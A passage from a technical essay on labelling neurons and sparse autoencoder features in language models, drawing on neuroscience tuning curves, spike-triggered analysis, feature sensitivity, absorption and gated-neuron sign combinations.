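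In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed on each token was about 20 times as high. The number also rose with model size in the other three families.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
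|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The falling share suggests that a larger part of each neuron's range has little effect on average, which helps anyone who labels neurons from strong activations. But explaining a whole prediction gets harder as the number rises, because there are more neurons to understand and more labels that could be wrong.

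The shares also show how much of a neuron's range a label might need to cover. If a model must keep 21.5% of its neurons on an average token, then it must keep the average neuron for 21.5% of tokens. That is over three times the 6% of tokens above the neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, the share is over six times that 6%.

These results differ from Goodfire's partly because the two studies count different neurons. The Goodfire model has a shared expert that processes every token, and the ablation left it untouched. If the shared expert's neurons are counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same limit.

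Neurons in mixtures of experts may also be easier to interpret. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee found that neurons in experts are consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models, and that the difference grows as each token goes to a smaller share of the experts.

The routing also selects inputs, which may explain some of this. An expert's neurons process only the tokens that the router sends them, so they can look selective simply because those tokens are already alike. inneratom-ai checked this in two models by grouping tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective as before. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated the check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so the explanation may not apply there.

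### What a small average loss can hide

A model's loss is an average over tokens, so a small rise could come from slight damage everywhere or severe damage in a few places. The loss on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the average loss is 2 and rises by 2.9%, or 0.058. If every token is affected equally, the probability of each correct token falls by about 6%. If all the damage falls on 1% of tokens, the loss on those tokens rises by 5.8, and the probability of each correct token falls by a factor of about 330.

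Damage to the model's predictions on a very rare subject would barely raise its average loss. If a subject accounts for one token in a million, dividing the probability the model gives the correct tokens there by 22,000 would raise the average loss by only 0.00001.

Experimental evidence indicates that the kind of damage can differ even when averages are similar. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* reports that language models did much worse on two tests of grammar when researchers set only the negative pre-activations of a small set of neurons to zero. A pre-activation is the sum that a neuron calculates before it applies its activation function. Unlike ReLU, the smoother functions in many language models turn negative sums into small negative numbers, which a researcher could easily dismiss as weak.

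They then did the same to a much larger set of other neurons, chosen so that perplexity rose by a similar amount. This time the models kept their grammar largely intact but did worse than before on tests of other abilities. The two interventions would have seemed about equally harmful from perplexity alone.

The choice of texts matters for the same reason. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one purpose of interpretability is to explain unexpected and harmful behaviour, which may not occur in ordinary text. The author asks which texts Goodfire used and suggests testing others, including gibberish, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. The post gives no evidence that weak activations matter more on such inputs. Researchers could test this by repeating the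 ablation on each kind of text and reporting the rise in loss for the worst-affected tokens as well as the average.

### How the threshold affects "one job"

The number of neurons that seem to have a single meaning also depends on how weak an activation researchers are willing to count. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and between 2% and 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata notes that these figures vary with the threshold for counting weak activations and with other choices, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations counted.

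One example is a neuron for Donald Trump, which responds more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another neuron responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to stories about other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Cammarata argues that looking at weaker activations usually brings in more related things and seldom makes a neuron unintelligible.

This is a reasonable defence of the claim that such neurons are understandable, but it doesn't make "the *Titanic*" an accurate label at every threshold. If everything above zero counts as active, a broader label such as "sea travel in the age of steam" might fit better. Someone who wants to know what the neuron mainly does could use the first label, but predicting when it will be active requires knowing that it also responds to steam engines.

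Some weak activations that look unrelated may also have a common purpose. Cammarata found that the *Titanic* neuron was often active where the next word was "boat". The labelling tool had missed this because it used only the text before each token. Bricken and colleagues' DNA feature was similarly active on a short prefix that isn't DNA but usually comes before it, and removing the feature made the model worse at predicting the sequence that followed.

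Cammarata is wary of using one threshold for all neurons, because their activations have different natural ranges, and prefers to base each neuron's threshold on its behaviour. The ranges do differ, but choosing each threshold separately risks double dipping. A researcher who sees where a label stops fitting and then sets the threshold just above that point will find that almost every neuron has one job. Researchers could avoid this by choosing the rule for setting thresholds before reading the examples, or by reporting how well the label fits at several thresholds.

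## Tuning curves in neuroscience: the peak and the slope

Neuroscientists usually name a neuron after whatever excites it most, much as researchers label a network unit from its top-activating examples. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a neuron's firing rate, or how often it spikes, is the closest equivalent to a unit's activation. But the stimulus that makes a neuron fire fastest isn't always the easiest one to identify from its firing.

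To describe a neuron, researchers vary one property of a stimulus, *s*, and plot the neuron's average firing rate at each value. This plot is called a tuning curve, f(s), and is typically bell-shaped with a single peak. *Tuning in to How Neurons Distinguish between Stimuli* (Inman, 2006) gives the example of stripes flashed in front of a cat. Some neurons fire rapidly in response to vertical stripes, others fire rapidly in response to horizontal stripes, and both groups respond at an intermediate level to diagonal stripes.

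Neuroscientists call a neuron "vertical" if it fires most in response to vertical stripes. Butts and Goldman (2006) explain in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* that this habit is intuitive because high firing rates are the easiest to tell from background firing. But the neuron's firing rate also changes as the stripes tilt, and it changes fastest on the sides of its bell-shaped tuning curve.

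### Telling similar stimuli apart

Suppose a neuron fires 20 spikes on average when a line is at 0°, the peak of its tuning curve, and the curve is a bell with a width σ of 30°. Suppose also that its spike counts follow Poisson statistics, a standard model in which the variance of the count equals its mean. If the line turns from 0° to 5°, the average count falls from 20 to 19.7. This change is almost impossible to detect, because the count varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of about 4.5. If the line turns from 40° to 45°, the average falls from 8.2 to 6.5, and the standard deviation is only about 2.7. Relative to the noise, the second change is ten times as large.

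Fisher information measures how well a response distinguishes a stimulus from its immediate neighbours. For Poisson spike counts it is

I(s) = f′(s)² / f(s)

where f′(s) is the slope of the tuning curve. A steep slope raises it because a small change in the stimulus then makes a large change in the count. A high firing rate lowers it because larger counts are noisier.

If the neuron never fires without a suitable stimulus, its bell-shaped curve is f(s) = A exp(−s²/2σ²), where *A* is the height of the peak and *s* is the distance from it. The slope is −s f(s)/σ², so

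I(s) = s² f(s) / σ⁴

This is zero at the peak, where *s* is 0. It is greatest where s² = 2σ², at a distance of √2σ on either side. The firing rate there is A/e, or about 37% of its maximum. For the neuron in the example:

| Distance from the peak | Average spikes | Fisher information, share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 20 | 0% |
| 15° | 17.6 | 30% |
| 30° | 12.1 | 82% |
| 42° | 7.4 | 100% |
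| 60° | 2.7 | 74% |
| 90° | 0.2 | 14% |

The curve is steepest at 30°, but a small change is easiest to detect further from the peak, because the lower firing rate there brings less noise. Background firing moves this best point back towards the steepest point. For neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, Butts and Goldman give an average width of 22.2° and average background firing of 16% of the peak rate. With these figures, the best point is about 28° from the peak, instead of 31° with no background firing.

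A researcher who collected only the lines that most excite such a neuron would therefore see lines near 0°, where its firing is least useful for detecting a small change in angle.

### When the peak carries the most information

Fisher information measures only how well responses distinguish a stimulus from its immediate neighbours. A count of 20 spikes doesn't help tell 0° from 5°, but it nearly rules out 90°, where the average count is 0.2. Butts and Goldman therefore used a measure that takes all possible stimuli into account.

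They start with the uncertainty about the stimulus before anyone observes the neuron, measured as the entropy H(S). A response *r* reduces the uncertainty to H(S | r), so the information in that response is

i(r) = H(S) − H(S | r)

A stimulus can produce many different responses. The stimulus's score is the average of i(r) over those responses, weighted by how often each occurs when the stimulus is present.

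In Butts and Goldman's model neuron, which had a tuning width of 30°, the best-encoded stimuli were 37° from the peak when noise was low. When they made the noise four times as large, the best-encoded stimulus was the one at the peak. A medium firing rate becomes ambiguous with more noise, because noise may have raised a low rate or lowered a high one, but a very high rate can only come from stimuli near the peak.

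Butts and Goldman also found that more noise moves the best-encoded stimulus from the slope to the peak in neurons modelled on real recordings. A V1 neuron with the average firing rate best encoded the stimulus at its peak, even though the Fisher information there is exactly zero. A neuron firing three times as much has less noise relative to its average, and it best encoded stimuli on its slopes, although the peak came close. The cricket has four neurons that respond to wind direction, with peaks 90° apart. At the measured noise level, each of them best encoded winds 67° from its peak, but with three times as much noise, each best encoded winds at its peak. When Butts and Goldman measured what one neuron adds to the other three, the peak was best only at five times the measured noise, because a group averages out some of the noise.

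Which part of a tuning curve is most informative can depend more on the task than on the noise. The slope is always better for telling whether a stimulus lies 3° to one side of an angle or 3° to the other, but the peak is better for telling opposite directions apart at every noise level tested. *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task* (2015) attributes the peak's advantage to the response there, which differs more from background activity than any other response does.

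Finding out roughly what a unit responds to is a coarse task of this kind, which favours top-activating examples. Finding where the response begins, or why one input gives an activation of 5 and a similar one gives 3, is a fine task that requires examples from the slopes.

### Looking back from each spike

A tuning curve also depends on the researcher choosing the right property to vary. In spike-triggered analysis, researchers avoid this choice by showing a neuron a long random sequence of stimuli and examining what came before each spike. Like labelling from active inputs, this method selects stimuli by the neuron's response.

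Chichilnisky (2001), in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses*, explains the simplest version. The stimulus is a flickering checkerboard in which every square changes at random. If **s**ₜ is the list of brightness values shown just before time *t*, measured from their average, and nₜ is the number of spikes at that time, the spike-triggered average is

**a** = Σ nₜ**s**ₜ / Σ nₜ

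For one cell in a monkey's retina, the average stimulus before a spike was a short film of a small patch getting brighter, with a faint darker ring around it. The film had no visible pattern earlier than about 200 milliseconds before the spike, which shows how far back the stimulus affected the cell's firing.

The spike-triggered average describes the cell properly only if the stimuli are symmetric, meaning that all patterns of the same overall strength are equally likely. Chichilnisky also assumes that the cell adds up the brightness values with fixed weights **w**, and that its firing rate depends only on the total. Every stimulus then has a mirror image on the other side of **w** that is equally likely and produces the same firing rate. Averaging the two cancels everything that isn't in the direction of **w**, so the spike-triggered average is proportional to **w**.

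Without this symmetry, the average reflects patterns in the stimulus as well as what the cell responds to. If two squares usually brightened together, both would appear in the average even if the cell responded to only one. Text has many such patterns. For example, most long English passages that activate a unit contain the word "the", whatever the unit responds to.

The general remedy is to compare the stimuli that came before spikes with all the stimuli shown. Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues (2006), in *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, derive this from Bayes' theorem:

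P(spike | s) = P(s | spike) × P(spike) / P(s)

This is the formula that connects a label's precision to its recall, with a spike in place of an active unit and the stimulus in place of the labelled property. If bright flashes come before 30% of a neuron's spikes and also make up 30% of all stimuli, the neuron is as likely to fire after a bright flash as it is on average. If they make up only 5% of stimuli, it is six times as likely to fire after a bright flash as it is on average.

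Neuroscientists who generate their own stimuli know P(s) from the start, whereas the labeller of a unit has to estimate it from the corpus.

### Features that suppress a neuron

The comparison matters most for features that stop a neuron from firing, because the stimuli that come before spikes largely lack them. Suppose a striped pattern suppresses a neuron whether the stripes are light on dark or dark on light. In the table, these two versions have strengths of opposite sign, and the experimenter shows each strength equally often.

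| Strength of the pattern | Share of all stimuli | Chance of a spike | Share of stimuli before spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 20% | 2% | 8% |
| −1 | 20% | 5% | 21% |
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 42% |
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 21% |
| 2 | 20% | 2% | 8% |

The average strength is zero both before spikes and overall, so the spike-triggered average does not show the pattern. The effect appears in the variance, which is 2 for all the stimuli but only about 1.1 for those before spikes.

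A researcher could not work this out from the last column alone. The pattern is usually weak or absent before a spike, but that would also be true if the experimenter had rarely shown strong versions and they had no effect on the neuron. The same problem arises with the invented unit that is active on "stop" unless "please" comes before it.

Schwartz and colleagues search for such patterns using spike-triggered covariance, a method that calculates the variance in every direction at once. Directions with less variance before spikes than overall are suppressive. Directions with more variance correspond to patterns that excite the neuron whether they are light on dark or dark on light.

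They tested the method on simulated neurons whose features they already knew. One imitated a complex cell, a common type in V1 that responds equally to a pattern and its negative. The simulation used 50,000 stimuli and produced 4,298 spikes. The spike-triggered average was close to zero because each pattern cancelled its negative, but two directions with unusually high variance revealed the features that drove the cell. Another neuron, simulated with 250,000 stimuli and 30,444 spikes, had one exciting feature and two suppressive ones. The average recovered the exciting feature, and two directions with unusually low variance recovered the suppressive ones. Researchers had already used the method to find suppressive features like these in real cells in the retina and V1.

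Variances differ a little by chance. To account for this, Schwartz and colleagues shift the record of spikes in time, so that each spike is paired with an unrelated stimulus, and repeat the analysis 1,000 times. They accept a direction only if its variance falls outside the range that these shifted records produce. Labelling projects could use the same check by giving the labeller random inputs instead of ones that activate the unit and seeing how often it still reports a pattern.

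Spike-triggered covariance has stricter requirements than the spike-triggered average. The stimuli must follow a Gaussian distribution, which ordinary photographs and texts do not. Aljadeff, Segev and colleagues (2013), in *Spike Triggered Covariance in Strongly Correlated Gaussian Stimuli*, describe the underlying comparison as a common way to find which inputs matter to many biological systems, not just neurons.

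### The most and least exciting images

Random checkerboards almost never contain complicated shapes, so they work less well for neurons that respond to such shapes. Neuroscientists now often train a deep network, which they call a digital twin, to predict a neuron's responses, and then test the network on far more images than an animal could view.

In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026, first released in 2025), Karantzas, Franke and colleagues recorded neurons in V1 and in V4, a later area that responds to curves, textures and colours. They kept the neurons whose responses their twins predicted well, 443 of 453 in V1 and 205 of 394 in V4. They then ran 1.2 million photographs through the twins to find the most and least activating ones for each neuron. They also synthesised images by starting from random noise and adjusting it in small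 steps to make the predicted firing rate as high or as low as possible. These synthesised images are called the neuron's most and least exciting inputs.

Many neurons fired steadily while the animal looked at a grey screen, which left room for the firing rate to fall as well as rise. For most of the neurons, including 168 of the 205 in V4, responses were spread fairly evenly around this baseline rather than being mostly weak with a few strong ones. In these neurons, one feature excited the neuron and a different feature suppressed it, and the least activating images resembled one another about as much as the most activating ones did.

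This result wasn't inevitable, since when Karantzas and colleagues simulated an ideal complex cell, its least activating images had nothing obvious in common. The low end of a neuron's range can therefore be just a collection of images that fail to excite it, and researchers have to look at the images to find out whether it is.

For V4 neurons of this kind, both the most and the least activating images helped to predict responses to other images. An image's similarity to them explained 23% of the variation in predicted responses, compared with 4% when random images were used instead. Replacing only the most activating or only the least activating images with random ones also made the predictions worse. For the neurons with few strong responses, only the most activating images helped. Even using both extremes left most of the variation unexplained, so they are an incomplete description of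 a neuron.

Most of these results come from the twins, as Karantzas and colleagues acknowledge. Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, provide more direct evidence. They used models of V4 neurons to choose, from 500,000 photographs, ten predicted to excite each neuron and ten predicted to suppress it, then showed them to a monkey while recording the real neurons. The typical response to the exciting images was at the 98.5th percentile of responses to random photographs, and to the suppressing images at the 5.5th. The suppressing images also reduced firing below its level during the blank grey screen that followed, so they weren't merely failing to excite the neurons. Knowing which images excited a neuron was little help in predicting which would suppress it.

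### Describing both ends in words

In *Letting the neural code speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) applied automated labelling to the same kind of digital twin. A language model read detailed captions of each neuron's 15 most activating images and described what the images had in common. For neurons with enough baseline firing, it did the same for the 15 least activating images. An image generator then drew new pictures from the descriptions, and a program rotated, resized and shifted them to get the strongest effect. The table gives the percentage of neurons for which the best picture produced a response in the top or bottom 5% of the neuron's responses to photographs. The last column gives the percentage for random images adjusted in the same way.

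| Area and target | Pictures drawn from descriptions | Random images |
|---|---|---|
| V4, top 5% | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, bottom 5% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, top 5% | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, bottom 5% | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The descriptions contain real information about the neurons. The descriptions of V1 neurons mention the edges and stripe widths that neuroscientists already knew about, although nobody had given the model this knowledge. Lad and colleagues suggest that the features suppressing V1 neurons may be too fine to put into words.

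The test is still lenient. Drawing pictures to fit a description is a positive hypothesis test, so it can't reveal other kinds of image that would excite the neuron equally well. Because only the best picture counts, a description could pass even if most of the pictures that fit it had little effect. The test also covers only the two extremes, so a description can score perfectly without predicting how the neuron responds on the slopes.

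### How far artificial units are like neurons

The argument about selection applies to units just as it does to neurons, because Bayes' theorem holds for both, but the argument about the peak and the slope applies only partly to units.

A neuron's response to the same image varies, so Karantzas and colleagues showed each test image to the monkeys between 20 and 50 times to average out the variation. A network unit needs no such repetition, since the same input normally produces the same activation. The Poisson formula therefore doesn't apply to units, and the case for the peak in noisy conditions may not either.

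But Butts and Goldman count as variability anything that changes the response other than the property being studied. A unit labelled "citations" has different activations on different citations, perhaps because of their length or language. These differences act like noise for anyone trying to tell from the activation alone whether the text is a citation. If they are large, a medium activation is ambiguous and a very high one is the best evidence of a citation.

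The slope is also harder to define for most units because their inputs, such as citations and recipes, lack the natural order that angles have. A researcher can create an order by changing a text a little at a time, then record the activation at each step.

Biological neurons and artificial units also differ in baseline firing. Many artificial units pass through ReLU, so their activation is zero for any input that would push them below zero. Gondur and colleagues measured how lopsided the responses to photographs were, on a scale where 0 means two similar tails and about 2 means a single long upper tail. The median was 0.87 for V4 neurons, 2.06 for units in a middle layer of ResNet-50, and 4.43 for units in a late layer. Units that can go well below zero, such as the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, match the V4 neurons more closely.

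Neuroscientists also don't know everything that affects a neuron. Karantzas and colleagues think their V4 twins did less well partly because the twins left out the edges of each picture and the pictures shown just before it. Researchers studying an artificial network can record every value that reaches a unit and test a guess on the unit itself instead of on a model of it.

Gondur and colleagues compared ten modelled V4 neurons with ten ResNet-50 units by asking people to predict which of two images would produce the larger response. Some people first saw example images from one or both ends of the response range, while others saw none, and everyone learned the right answer after each trial. For the V4 neurons, people did best after seeing both ends, and seeing only the most exciting images was about as good as seeing none. For the ResNet-50 units, seeing only the most activating images was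 as good as seeing both ends. The ResNet-50 result supports using top-activating examples for units with a single long tail, at least when people interpret the examples.

Gondur and colleagues trained small networks to imitate ResNet-50 units, using 2,000 images for each unit. Training on the most activating images worked better than training on random ones, but a mixture of the most and least activating images worked best, even for units that were active on only 5% of images. They illustrate the reason with a unit that detects dogs. A network trained only on pictures of dogs may fit small differences in breed, size or fur and never learn that the unit doesn't respond to cats, aeroplanes or fruit.

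## Inputs on which a unit is silent or negative

A labeller who reads only active inputs never sees the inputs that leave a unit silent (an activation of zero) or make its activation negative. Suppose the label is "mathematics". Even some texts about algebra may leave the unit silent, which lowers the label's precision. A text about physics may also leave it silent, which suggests that "mathematics" is a better label than "science". If the unit can go negative, poems may push its activation as far below zero as equations push it above, in which case "mathematics" describes only its positive activations.

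### Silence on texts that resemble the active ones

The 2023 audit of GPT-2 XL labels looked for such gaps by having a model write sentences to fit each label. But when a neuron does not activate on one of those sentences, either the label is inaccurate or the neuron responds unreliably to something the label describes well. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) avoided this ambiguity by leaving the label out of the test.

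Researchers in one study searched two million tokens of text for passages that activate a sparse autoencoder feature, meaning that they raise its value above zero. For each feature, they kept the ten passages with the strongest activations and five more chosen at random, with stronger activations more likely to be picked. GPT-4.1-mini then generated ten new passages similar to these 15. For one feature, the original passages mentioned a $600 watermelon and someone who ate 9.1 pounds of watermelon in one sitting, and the new ones included a sorbet recipe and a watermelon-eating competition. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it.

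This estimates P(active | C), where C means "resembles the active examples" instead of "fits the label". In early trials, Tian and colleagues also gave the model an automated description of the feature, but the new passages then activated the feature less often, apparently because some descriptions were too general or imprecise.

The main results come from an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Most features were highly sensitive, but of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those were at 0.2 or less. Ten passages per feature is a small sample, but chance can explain only a few of these cases. If every feature had a true sensitivity of 0.9 and the passages were independent, only about two of the 1,347 would score 0.5 or less.

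GPT-4.1-mini may have written poor imitations. To test this, Tian and colleagues had people compare 102 passages with a feature's examples without knowing where each passage came from. The raters judged 79% of the 62 new passages that had not activated the feature to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 passages that did activate it. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated.

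These ratings don't prove that the gaps are arbitrary, since a feature may depend on a detail that both the model and the human judges missed. Either way, a label based on what the examples obviously share would have low precision.

The 6% rate of low sensitivity among interpretable features may not hold for the whole autoencoder. Tian and colleagues excluded features that were active on fewer than 15 passages, and features that often stopped activating when the passages were shortened. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled passed both filters.

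Sensitivity also falls as autoencoders grow. It averaged between 0.92 and 0.94 in autoencoders with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million, so the share of similar texts that do not activate a feature roughly doubled. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in smaller autoencoders of seven designs, including one developed specifically to avoid scaling problems.

### How a specific feature silences a general one

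Larger autoencoders tend to have more specific features, and training can make a specific feature activate in place of a general one on some inputs. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines it as occurring when the feature for a parent concept, such as mathematics, is inactive on part of a child concept that lies wholly inside the parent, such as algebra.

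To see why training produces this, suppose that a network represents "mathematics" and "algebra" by perpendicular unit vectors **m** and **a**. Every algebra text is also a mathematics text, so the network's activations on it are **m** + **a**. An autoencoder with one feature for each vector would reproduce this exactly, with both features active at a strength of 1. But training penalises the total activation, which is 2.

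Training can reduce the penalty without making the autoencoder's approximation worse. If the algebra feature's direction changes from **a** to (**m** + **a**)/√2, which also has length 1, that feature can reproduce **m** + **a** by itself with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The mathematics feature is then redundant on algebra texts, so training drives its activation there to zero.

| Text | Arrangement | Mathematics feature | Algebra feature | Total |
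|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Either | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Algebra | Separate features | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Algebra | Absorption | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The saving depends on algebra never occurring without mathematics. If it sometimes did, the new direction would add **m** on inputs without mathematics, and the approximation would get worse.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four known features. The general feature was present in 25% of the data and a specific one in 5%. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When the specific feature occurred only alongside the general one, the autoencoder's general unit was inactive whenever the specific feature was present, so it missed a fifth of the cases it should have covered.

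The same pattern appears in a real autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. One of its features seems to stand for "starts with S" and is active on most words that do, but not on "short". A second feature, which is active on variants of "short", points slightly in the "starts with S" direction. It is only about a fifth as aligned with that direction as the main feature, but it activates on "short" about five times as strongly as the main feature normally does, so it contributes about as much of that direction.

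To check that the model used this contribution, Chanin and colleagues asked it for the first letter of "short" and removed the second feature. Removing it had a far larger effect on the answer than removing any other feature. After they took the "starts with S" component out of the second feature, removing the rest of it no longer had a significant effect.

A labeller could read twenty words that activate the main feature without suspecting that it fails to activate on some words that start with S. The right label would be something like "words that start with S, except 'short' and perhaps some others", and the exceptions depend on which other features the autoencoder has. Labelling one of those other features "short" is also incomplete, because that feature carries information about spelling too.

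Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested. It was more common in autoencoders with more features, or with fewer features active at once. They think their measure underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main features are completely silent and one other feature clearly takes over. Absorption is therefore a plausible reason for the lower sensitivity of large autoencoders, although nobody has shown how much of the decline it explains.

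The word "absorption" sometimes means something else. In *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), it means that a family of specific concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, collapses into one shared "fruit" direction. Suppose a text contains *k* of these concepts, each active feature costs λ, and α measures how far each concept differs from the shared direction. Separate features cost λk and reproduce the text exactly. One shared feature costs λ plus an error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

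λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For two concepts with α = 0.5, the shared feature has a lower loss if λ is above 0.5. This kind of absorption leaves no separate feature for apples, but it doesn't stop the general one from activating.

### The number of features allowed to be active

A feature can also be silent because of a limit on how many features can be active at once. A TopK autoencoder gives every feature a score on each input, keeps the *k* highest scores, and sets the rest to zero, along with any negative scores among the *k*. A feature can therefore fall silent because other features scored slightly higher, even if its own score hardly changed.

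In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often features stayed active when a text was paraphrased. They trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and varied *k* separately from the total number of features. The table gives the average sensitivity of features active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs.

| What varied | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features kept per input (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
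| Features in total (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Raising *k*, the number of features kept per input, lowered sensitivity by 15 percentage points, while the total number of features made little difference. A higher *k* also made the autoencoder's approximation more accurate, so someone choosing *k* by accuracy alone would have picked the setting with the least sensitive features.

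Features can drop out on paraphrases because, when *k* is large, those just above the cutoff often score only slightly higher than those just below it, and a small change in wording can reverse their order. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out on 94.1% of paraphrases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues then added a training objective that keeps active features ranked above their nearest competitors on paraphrases. It raised sensitivity by 8.8 percentage points on new texts, with little loss of accuracy.

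Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend, with slightly higher sensitivity in autoencoders that had more active features. But the two studies tested different things. A paraphrase can remove the word that a feature responds to, whereas the texts from GPT-4.1-mini were meant to keep whatever the examples had in common. Huang, Jiang and colleagues also call a feature rare if it is active on at least 0.5% of inputs, which is nearly 50 times the average rate in the million-feature autoencoder.

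Both trends could be real, since allowing few active features encourages absorption, while allowing many lets in features that only just qualify. The best number of active features would then depend on which effect causes more silence in a particular autoencoder.

### How a near miss changes a label

A near miss is an input that resembles the active ones but leaves the unit silent. It is called a hard negative when researchers use it to score a label. Near misses can help distinguish between labels that fit all the active examples equally well.

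Chanin and colleagues describe a feature, number 7112 in another Gemma autoencoder, whose top-activating tokens include "la" in the middle of a Croatian or Serbian word, "li" at the end of the name "Søli", and the web-page tag "li". These tokens fit the obvious label, "tokens that start with the letter L", but they also fit "tokens that start with a lowercase l" and "tokens that contain a lowercase l". The table compares the three labels' predictions for four test tokens.

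| Token | Starts with "L" or "l" | Starts with "l" | Contains "l" |
|---|---|---|---|
| li | Active | Active | Active |
| Li | Active | Silent | Silent |
| il | Silent | Silent | Active |
| oven | Silent | Silent | Silent |

More examples like "li" don't help us choose between the labels, because every label predicts that the feature will be active on them, and "oven" doesn't help because every label predicts silence. Two near misses, "Li" and "il", can be enough. If the feature is silent on "Li", the first label is wrong, and if it is also silent on "il", the third is wrong too.

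Chanin and colleagues concluded that 7112 is probably a lowercase feature, because they also found a feature whose top examples have a capital "L", including "LIFT" and "Louise". A classifier that used both features recognised tokens starting with the letter significantly better than one that used either alone. This division into narrower features is called feature splitting. It is easier to deal with than absorption, because each feature has a simple label.

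Absorption can make a near miss misleading. A labeller who tests the "starts with S" feature on "short" will find it silent, and might decide that the feature excludes adjectives or words about size. Testing "small", "slow" and "sharp" would help to check this. The labeller could also check which other features are active on "short", since a feature for that word suggests absorption rather than an exclusion based on meaning. One near miss is enough to refute a label meant to have no exceptions, but choosing a replacement usually takes several near misses.

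The sensitivity test also produces near misses. A feature with a sensitivity of 0.86 is silent on an average of 1.4 of its ten new passages, and most of these closely resemble the passages that activate it. Tian and colleagues suggest using these near misses to study the boundary between inputs that activate a feature and those that don't.

A precise boundary matters most when people act on a label. Choi and colleagues found in pilot experiments that changing a model's behaviour through its neurons works better if the labels also predict related contexts in which a neuron is not relevant. Using their tool, they also found supposed "bible" neurons that were active on texts unrelated to the Bible. A labeller who found only near misses would not have caught this error.

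### Four sign combinations

The features so far have activations of zero or more, but neurons in many current language models can go well below zero. These neurons are gated: each one calculates two weighted sums of its inputs, a gate *g* and a second signal *u*, and multiplies them after passing the gate through a smooth function called Swish:

activation = Swish(g) × u, where Swish(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

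Swish(*g*) is close to *g* when the gate *g* is large and positive, and slightly negative when *g* is negative, though never below about −0.28. The gate mainly controls the size of the activation, and the second signal usually controls its sign, but a negative gate flips that sign.

| Gate | Second signal | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 |

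An activation of 0.54 could therefore come from two negative numbers or from two small positive ones. A list of the highest activations will almost always show cases where both are positive, because a negative gate makes large values hard to reach.

In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) built a tool that shows the strongest examples of each sign combination separately. They ran the language model OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and kept up to 16 texts for each combination. One neuron in the last layer shows why separating them can matter. Its weights suggest that a positive activation makes the model more likely to produce the word "again".

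The strongest positive activations have no obvious pattern. One is on "door" and the next is on the end of "volcanoes". In 67.7% of cases the gate is positive and the second signal is negative, so the activation is negative. In these cases the next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". But when the gate and the second signal are both negative, which happens 17.3% of the time, the strongest examples are clearly about "again". Many are on "once", where "again" is a likely next word.

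These last activations never exceed 1.58, while activations on inputs with two positive numbers reach 3.48. A labeller who read only the inputs with the highest activations, or only those with the highest and lowest, would miss the one group that explains what the neuron's weights had suggested.

Gerstner and Schütze chose this neuron because they already knew from its weights that it was related to "again", so this case can't show how often a weak combination has the clearest meaning. It does show that sorting examples by sign can mix two different kinds of positive activation.

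### A label for each pole

Most projects that consider negative activations use only two groups, positive and negative. Choi and colleagues collected separate examples for each sign and gave each sign its own label. A language model proposed 25 labels per sign for each unit, and a program kept the one with the best score, leaving 917,504 labels for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

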